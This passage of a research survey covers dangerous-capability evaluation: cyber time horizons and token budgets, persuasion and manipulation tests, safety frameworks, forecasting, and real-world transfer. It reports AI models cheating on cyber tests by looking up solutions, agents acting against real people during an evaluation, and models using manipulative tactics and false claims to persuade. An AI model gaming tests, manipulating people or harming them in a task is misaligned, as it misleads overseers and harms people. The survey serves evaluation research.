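Peters called this a rough research note, and the 6-minute figure is fragile. About two-thirds of the tasks were terminal exercises that would take a person four minutes at most. Most of the human times were estimates made with help from an AI model. For tasks in the CyBench collection, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each one in competition. These elite teams are probably faster than the professionals METR hires, and faster human times produce shorter horizons. Models had one attempt at each task.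 On the security puzzles, they could make at most 15 or 25 tool calls, and one of these puzzles had taken the first successful team 25 hours, so some failures may reflect the limit on tool calls rather than the model's ability.

Peters and Jack Payne then planned a larger study with repeated attempts, a wider range of tasks and time estimates from a professional. Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that the work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia. Lyptus's 2026 study used 291 tasks and drew on ten professional security practitioners. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a 50% horizon of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of 2 million tokens. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the period since 2019,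 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

The recent doubling times from Peters, Lyptus and AISI are all close to five months, even though their tasks and human completion times differ. The horizons are harder to compare because Lyptus requires 50% success and AISI requires 80%. In METR's software tests, GPT-5's horizon was more than five times longer at 50% than at 80%.

### How the token budget moves the crossing

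Both groups found that a larger token budget greatly lengthened the horizon. AISI's figures below come from its *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026.

| Result | Success rate | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million |
| AISI, one recent model | 80% | about 40 minutes at 2.5 million | about 4 hours at 50 million |
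| AISI, the best models | 80% | about 2 hours at 2.5 million | about 14 hours at 50 million |

If a developer had decided to add safeguards once a model could complete half of the eight-hour cyber tasks it attempted, GPT-5.3 Codex would fall well short of that threshold in the 2-million-token test and comfortably exceed it in the 10-million-token test. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, the gap between the two results equals about ten months of progress.

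The 10.5-hour figure may be somewhat inflated, though. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, says that the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with the larger budget. If these were fresh attempts, the model got a second try at the tasks it had failed, while its lucky successes still counted. A task it could solve half the time would then count as solved 75% of the time, even if the extra tokens made no difference.

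AISI's analysis of its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks suggests why token budgets matter so much for long tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens from an agent, so a cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Tokens can't be the only limit on the length of tasks a model can do. If they were, then by AISI's relationship between token budget and task length, a budget 20 times larger should let a model do tasks at least 20 times longer, but the horizons in AISI's tests grew only six- or sevenfold.

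The 14-hour figure warrants caution too, because the suite's longest task in May was 12 hours. The 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more under the same cap. That figure may describe the fitted trend rather than any one model, or failures on shorter tasks may have lowered the fitted curve.

A larger token budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. As a rough illustration, that difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, whereas AISI noted in March 2026 that many older models lost track of their work and soon stopped improving. A fixed cap therefore most limits the newest models, which safety teams most need to measure.

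Comparisons between models may be less sensitive to the token limit. On narrow tasks, AISI matched the open model GLM-5.2 with closed models released four months earlier. The matches stayed the same when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks. Such comparisons help estimate how far one group of models trails another, but they don't show how close either group is to a threshold.

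The budget for a threshold test should depend on what an attacker could afford. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy suggests that a low cap would exclude attacks an ordinary criminal could easily afford. As token prices fall, more people will be able to afford larger budgets. AISI now tests the best models at several budgets and is trying to find the point at which more tokens no longer allow them to complete harder tasks.

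### When a pass is not a solution

Cheating can raise a model's score, whereas a tight token cap can lower it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Stricter instructions reduced cheating but did not stop it. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

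Cheating could distort a success curve as well as raise it. If published solutions exist for the hardest competition tasks, a model that looks them up may appear to solve tasks far beyond its ability. Cutting off internet access prevents this and may also make testing safer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents with internet access acted against real people during a cyber evaluation, which led AISI to pause its highest-risk tests. AISI had resumed most evaluations by October, and Zero Energy ran without internet access. Testing offline makes a pass more trustworthy, but it may also underestimate what the model could do in a real attack, where it would normally be online.

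## Can persuasion be tested at graded difficulty?

Researchers have measured how well AI models persuade people in experiments with tens of thousands of participants, but they have barely begun to order persuasion tasks by difficulty. A program can check whether a model has broken into a test network, but success at persuasion is usually measured as a shift in someone's opinion, and the size of that shift depends on the person and the issue as well as the model. Some persuasion tests have a clear pass mark, but the best-known of these replace the person with another AI model.

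### Why persuasion lacks a dial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100. The treatment group then talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to move them towards a set position. Afterwards the researchers compared this group's average rating with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and found an average effect of 9.4 points.

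An average shift of 10 points doesn't show how many people a model has persuaded. Everyone might have moved 10 points, or one person in ten might have moved 100 points while the rest didn't move. These two cases could count very differently toward a threshold for "substantially" changing beliefs.

Researchers can create a pass mark by picking a point on the scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), counted an opinion as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the model's side. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 has flipped, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 hasn't, so the result depends on how many participants start near the middle.

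It is also unclear what to vary to make a persuasion test harder. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who disagreed with a position moved further towards it, by 15.2 points on average, probably because people who already agree have little room left on the scale. If a test graded difficulty by initial disagreement, the levels meant to be harder would then show larger shifts in opinion.

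How much a model persuades people also depends heavily on the issue. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. With a plain prompt and a yes-or-no measure of opinion, the models shifted opinion by an average of 13.3 percentage points on the minimum wage and 21.0 on college tuition for immigrants. On the minimum wage, the four models ranged only from 12.1 to 15.7 points, so changing the issue mattered more than changing the model.

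Some obvious traits do little to predict who will be hard to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people's familiarity with language models, trust in them and breadth of news sources made no detectable difference to how much a model changed their views.

Item response theory could in principle estimate difficulty from results, but it needs several models to attempt the same tasks. A conversation may change a person's opinion, so a second model wouldn't face the same task with that person. Researchers therefore use new people for each attempt, and could at best estimate how difficult each issue is, not each person. The third experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues had 19,812 participants and 697 issues, or about 28 people per issue, split between four models and the comparison groups. The total is plenty for comparing the models' average effects, but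 28 people per issue is far too few for estimating each issue's difficulty. There seems to be no published item response model of persuasion.

### Model size, later training and accuracy

Much the same team had earlier studied single messages rather than conversations. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 24 models to write 720 messages on ten US political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. The work appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. The models ranged from about 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the size of GPT-4, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024).

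Persuasiveness rose with model size, but with sharply diminishing returns. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come simply from writing coherently and staying on topic. Making a model larger helps little once it can do this reliably.

This may be a limit of short messages rather than of models. In the later study, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A test based on single messages could therefore make models look closer to their limit than they are.

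The conversation study also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, developers' finished models | 0.6 |
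| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equal in scale, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from OpenAI's later training. The researchers' trend predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models whose developers did the later training themselves, the relationship between scale and persuasiveness was too weak to detect reliably.

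A second model scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Elicitation therefore matters as much for persuasion as for cybersecurity. A safety team that tested only the original small model would underestimate what someone with modest resources could do with it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the best combination of model, prompt and training.

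The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may be a side effect of the model's persuasiveness rather than its cause. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of checkable claims in a conversation.

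It is hard to judge danger from these scores because a model that changes minds with many true and relevant facts gets the same score as one that changes them just as much by misleading people. The size of the effect outside an experiment is also uncertain. About 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, which is evidence of lasting change, but the participants were paid to take part, and it isn't clear how many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes.

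### Games with a pass mark

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes two automatic tests in which one model tries to manipulate another. In one of them, MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tries to get money from a model that has been given $100 and told to be rational about it. GPT-4.5 got some money from GPT-4o in 57% of 1,000 conversations, the highest rate of any model tested. But it often asked for only $2 or $3, and OpenAI's deep research model got the most money overall, 21% of the total available. The ranking therefore depends on whether models are scored on how often they get any payment or on how much they get.

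In MakeMeSay, one model has a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to get a target model to say it first. The first model wins only if the target can't guess the codeword afterwards. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games against GPT-4o.

The UK AI Security Institute's version of *MakeMeSay*, a game in which a model tries to get its conversation partner to say a codeword, seems to be the only published persuasion test with a difficulty setting. Testers can choose lists of codewords from easy to very hard, on the assumption that rarer words are harder. The setting grades how hard it is to steer a conversation towards an unusual word, which is quite different from changing someone's mind.

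The trial published with the test doesn't compare its difficulty levels. GPT-4o won 7 of 20 games on a mixture of medium and hard words. In another four, it broke the rules by saying the codeword, so some of its failures reflect poor rule-following rather than weak persuasion. The 35% win rate is close to the 30% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o from 1,600 games, but 20 games give only a rough estimate.

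Another test sorts topics by how harmful they are. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, measures whether a model is willing to argue for a position, not whether it persuades anyone. In August 2025, four leading models nearly always tried to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and did so less often on clearly harmful ones. These categories can't serve as difficulty levels, because a model that refuses to argue for a position may still be very persuasive.

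xAI was still using MakeMeSay in 2026. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games and the older Grok 4 won 13%. xAI calls the game "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark" and concludes from the low score that the model's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk. That conclusion is reasonable if the score reflects the model's full ability. But the newer model did worse than its predecessor, which may mean that the scores depend on something other than persuasive skill. Grok 4.20's target was Grok 3 Mini, not the model GPT-4.5 played against, so its 8% can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 72%.

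A simulated target can face thousands of attempts from the same starting point, which no person can, and nobody is harmed. The results also partly agree with those from people. GPT-4.5 scored 72% in MakeMeSay, far above the 30% for an earlier GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was also more persuasive with people than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but only by 10.5 points to 8.6, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored higher than both, at 11.8.

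The simulation can also change how the persuading model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with a simulated person than with real participants. They suggest that real and simulated people interact differently with the model. A game of this kind can reveal a large difference between two models facing the same target, but a 72% win rate is almost no evidence of how many people a model could manipulate.

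### Manipulation in the safety frameworks

OpenAI once had a graded threshold for persuasion. The first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, rated persuasion, cybersecurity and other risks on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the highest level at which OpenAI would release a model under the old rules.

OpenAI was already reconsidering its tests when it published that rating. It noted that real influence operations often rely on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, and that the risk also depends on how widely someone distributes the content and how they tailor it to individuals. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and it now relies instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune found safety experts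 divided over the new framework as a whole. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, singled out the removal of persuasion as a change he could not accept.

OpenAI's concern about the tests is well founded, but it doesn't by itself justify dropping the persuasion category, since a company can track a risk even if it measures it badly. OpenAI's planned replacement framework could restore the category.

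Google, by contrast, added its harmful-manipulation threshold in September 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an early test against this threshold with 610 people in the UK. In the test, 421 people talked with a model that had been instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use, while 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both had more effect than the flashcards on most measures, but didn't differ significantly from each other. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near its alert threshold.

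A test of this size could easily miss a moderate improvement. Even if 421 people had talked with each model, the margin of error on the difference between two success rates near 50% would be about 7 percentage points.

Akbulut and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements, and could then act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. In finance, people who talked with the model changed sides more often than those who read cards, and were more willing to stake their bonus. The model did worst on health, where in one condition it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

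Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Google DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), says that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another. That counts against placing models on a single scale of manipulative ability.

Counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring whether people change their minds, though it is easier to automate. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. The two versions didn't differ significantly in their effect on people.

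In its April 2026 framework, Google kept the manipulation threshold. It added lower warning levels for significant but less than severe risks in some other areas, but not for manipulation. Google recommends only moderately strict security for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself.

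Research ethics limits how close these tests can get to the threshold. Evaluators can build a harder simulated network when models solve the old one, but they can't cause people serious harm to find out whether a model could do so. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements, and small sums of money. According to King, Google DeepMind is exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

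## Can a fitted curve predict when a threshold will be crossed?

A fitted curve can suggest a range of dates, but recent forecasts of this kind have missed by a few months to more than a year, usually because models improved faster than the curve predicted. Researchers extend curves along three axes, using each to answer a different question.

| Axis | Question | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
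| Release date | When will the best models reach this level? | Progress continues at its past rate, whatever drives it |
| Training compute (the computing power used to train a model) | How capable will a larger training run make a model? | Extra compute brings the same gains as before |
| Computing per task | What could an existing model do with a bigger budget? | Each increase in the budget keeps helping as much as the last |

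Forecasters most often predict ability from a model's release date, because these dates are public and most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. The date is a proxy for everything that raises ability over time, including larger training runs and better algorithms.

### Counting doublings

If a time horizon grows exponentially, the time it takes to reach a target is

doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

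AISI's cyber figures can be used to test this formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, or about 5.5 doublings. Those doublings would take 44 months, until May 2029, at the 8-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, or 26 months, until November 2027, at its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. Yet Claude Mythos Preview solved all of the suite's longest tasks within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release.

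Part of this gap could come from the starting point, because AISI fitted its trends to the best models of each period and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the line. But for the 4.7-month trend to reach 12 hours in eight months, it would have had to start at about 3 hours 40 minutes, 14 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon. Mythos Preview also came out well above the trend line itself, so the starting point is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

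The end point is more doubtful, because solving every long task doesn't guarantee an 80% horizon of 12 hours. AISI later estimated the best models' horizon at about 2 hours under the same token limit. Going from 16 minutes to 2 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or almost 14 months at the faster rate, and models did it in less than a year. By that estimate, the February trend was too slow by a few months rather than a year and a half.

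The 4.7-month estimate barely changed when AISI left out any one model, but that check doesn't account for the possibility that a new model will break the trend. AISI describes its curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and says its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

The trend in software would have given little warning that Mythos Preview would break the trend in cyber. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% time horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 excluding Mythos Preview, or every 4 months including it. The model therefore barely changed the software trend, although METR's tasks may have been too easy to show the full jump.

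### One year of software forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the faster recent pace continued.

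Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could build tasks hard enough to measure it.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives a rough result. Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the outcome is at the upper edge of Cotra's January range and far below the March guess. Six more weeks of growth at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the figure to about 52 hours. Neither forecast can be scored exactly because the test suite changed.

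Much of the difficulty in January was choosing which past trend to extend. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes on the suite METR introduced that month, and the forecast for a year later varies widely depending on the trend chosen.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Predicted horizon after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 2019 to 2025 | 17 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 37 hours |
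| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 92 hours |

The middle row's prediction came closest, but nothing in the January data showed that it would. The starting point was also uncertain, since METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Across that interval, the middle prediction ranges from 20 to 84 hours.

A constant doubling time also assumes that every doubling takes about the same effort. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails for short tasks in METR's data, and Cotra suspects it will fail for very long ones. Teams can split most large software projects into smaller pieces, so few year-long projects are a single task in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and pass work to one another, they might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, partly because dividing a six-month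 project cleanly could itself be a two-month task.

The rate of progress may change once AI contributes to AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

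### Scoring three benchmark forecasts

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. It fitted a straight line to models' Elo ratings by release date, extended the line, and used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score. The Elo ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The low forecast assumed a simple scaffold, and the high forecast assumed the best public scaffolds.

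| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 55% | 66% | 82%, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | None | Above 1, best models |

The high forecast was about 6 points too high for software repair and 16 points too low for cybersecurity. Its curve reaches 82% on Cybench around July 2026 and 90% in December. Opus 4.5 had already reached 82% when it came out in November 2025, more than half a year ahead of the forecast. Some of that gap may come from better elicitation, since Pimpale and colleagues had seen little effort to raise Cybench scores when they made the forecast.

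A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the expert baseline, and the central forecast for reaching it was December 2026. Models reached it about a year earlier, within the forecast's 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033. Because that interval spans nearly eight years, a result falling inside it is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate, and the interval gives a safety team little help in deciding when to have safeguards ready.

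Assumptions about elicitation affected the forecast dates as much as the trend did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one, so the forecast date for reaching 90% was March 2026 with strong elicitation and January 2028 without it. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts did not account for reasoning models, which use much more computing on each task.

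### Extending a curve over training compute

A developer knows how much compute it plans to use on its next model, so it can try to predict the model's performance before training ends. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. Most of its predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

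OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method needed problems that every smaller model had solved at least once, because success rates that are all zero show no trend. Like the filters that discard unsolved tasks, this excludes the problems that matter most for a threshold.

Zero scores were also central to a dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly. Researchers had noticed that models scored almost nothing on some tasks until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that such jumps depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per token, that rises to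 35%, and at 99%, to 90%.

A forecaster who scores each token can see progress while the whole-answer score is still near zero, which makes some jumps in that score predictable. The jumps still matter because a threshold for cyberattack concerns attacks that succeed, so the forecaster also has to work out how progress on parts of a task leads to success on the whole task.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the published scores of existing models instead of a newly trained series. One combined score captured about 80% of the variation between models across benchmarks, and scores of this kind helped to predict results on other tasks. But Pimpale and colleagues point out that this method needs several benchmark results from a new model family before it can predict that family's performance. Predicting from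 compute within one existing family avoids this delay but misses improvements in algorithms, so the predictions would tend to be too low.

Pimpale and colleagues compared compute and release dates as predictors of benchmark scores. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted curves to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. For models in general, compute was the better predictor, with a typical error of 10 percentage points against 15 for release dates. For the best models of each period, release dates were better, with a typical error of 8 points for the most accurate method based on dates and 10.5 for the most accurate one based on compute.

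Release dates probably predict poorly for models in general because developers release weak, cheap models alongside strong ones. Among the best models, a later date also reflects better algorithms, which a measure of compute leaves out. The compute figures covered only initial training and omitted later training and the compute a model uses when it runs. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so we can infer little from these errors about the accuracy of a forecast made years ahead.

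### Extending a curve over computing per task

Testing an existing model with a larger token budget can show what it might do for someone willing to spend more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. The last column gives the average gain divided by the size of the token increase, so that the benchmarks are comparable.

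| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

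Scores on TerminalBench rose very little with extra tokens because the token budget grew by only slightly more than a third. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. The rate of improvement on one benchmark therefore can't be assumed to hold on another. Results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

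McFadyen and colleagues also examined AISI's cyber results for up to ten models. On 71 self-contained puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On the simulated company network The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest and newest of the five, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 apparently did so because it had run out of steps it could do, and Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of them, so a flat curve is reassuring only in the first case.

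One model's curve is also a poor predictor of its successor's. On the cyber puzzles, newer models solved more tasks in at least two of five attempts, with the greatest improvement on the harder tasks. A developer that measured how much an older model gained from a tenfold budget, then added the same gain to a newer model's score, would probably underestimate the newer model's score at the larger budget.

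The gain also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. In AISI's cyber tests, the model always learned whether it had succeeded, so those curves apply to an attacker who gets the same information.

### Why the far end of the curve is uncertain

Results on easier tasks can determine the middle of a success curve while barely constraining its far end. In 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and its curve had a steepness of about 0.8 in METR's formula. If the true steepness were 0.6 or 1.0, with the same 50% horizon, the formula would predict different success rates on much longer tasks.

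| Steepness | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks | Task length at 10% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 62% | 15% | 89 hours |
| 0.8 | 66% | 9% | 36 hours |
| 1.0 | 70% | 5% | 21 hours |

For one-hour tasks, the success rates on the three curves differ by 8 points, a gap that a test with a few dozen tasks could easily miss. For 40-hour tasks, the highest success rate is almost three times the lowest. The task length at which the model still succeeds one time in ten varies more than fourfold, and that success rate might be enough for a patient attacker. All three curves also have the same assumed S-shape, and results on easy tasks can't show whether it holds for longer ones.

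Success rates don't always fall as tasks get longer. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter notes that the model solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, but about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. A curve that must fall with task length can't reproduce that pattern, so its estimates for the longest tasks depend on how the fit averages over the uneven results. AISI's cyber tasks weren't long enough to show how sharply the best models' reliability would drop on longer ones.

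An apparently accurate prediction can be weak evidence. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) fitted time horizons to general capability scores and predicted 16 hours for Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* later reported METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The two figures match, but predictions of 10 or 50 hours would also have fallen inside the interval. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or almost ten months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

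### An audit of the evidence

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public evidence couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 selected models and evidence up to 12 August 2026. Only seven of the models have both a published estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. All 35 models with downloadable weights have a compute estimate but no METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026, have no compute estimate.

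Seven models are too few to show how horizons depend on compute, especially since they come from a limited period and differ in many ways besides compute. Forecasters also can't safely assume that compute figures are missing at random, because developers decide what to disclose and the newest closed models are the ones without figures.

Changing the tests can also change the measured rate of progress. Across the seven models that link METR's original suite to the January 2026 one, Costa found that a doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A trend that doubled every 7 months on the old suite would therefore double every 5.8 months on the new one (95% interval about 5.0 to 6.9), with no change in the models. METR has since changed its tasks again, so a forecaster can't simply combine the November results with the older ones to calculate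 a new rate of progress.

The evidence also comes from few independent sources. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record (73%). By a standard measure of concentration, the results are about as concentrated as if they came from two equally represented sources. An error in METR's tasks or human completion times could affect all 52 results at once, so the smoothness of the trend is weaker confirmation than the same number of independent results would provide.

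Costa chose the 62 models by hand, so these percentages describe those models rather than the whole field. They are also based only on public data. A developer knows its own training compute and can test its models at many stages of training, so it has a much better basis for a forecast than outsiders checking its claims. Costa asks forecasters to state the exact test version, scaffold and token budget for each predicted date, and to decide in advance how they will score the forecast.

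## Do results on test tasks carry over to real work?

AI agents fail at real work much more often than their results on test tasks of similar length would suggest. The best evidence comes from research teams at AI companies, whose work is also what the capability thresholds for AI research cover. But the figures depend on who picks the tasks and who judges success, and tests can understate as well as overstate what models can do.

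### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated rates at which the agents succeed without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
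| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varies widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

Nobody timed people on these tasks. OpenAI described its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It used an estimate of how long a person would need as a proxy for difficulty. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This may raise the success rate, because agents probably do best on tasks with a clear outcome. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison and cautioned that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

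The main reason for that caution is that researchers choose what to delegate. If they keep the hardest work for themselves, the success rate on delegated tasks will overstate how well agents would do on research work as a whole. A change in what researchers delegate can also be mistaken for a change in the agents' ability. Suppose a team delegated only serving code in March, and agents succeeded 25% of the time. If by October 39% of the delegated tasks were monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and the rest were still serving code, the average would rise to 46% with no improvement in the agents. This example shows only how large the effect could be, because the real mix is more varied and the two success rates aren't limited to tasks of two to four hours. But OpenAI reported in September that monitoring was one of the uses that had grown notably since January.

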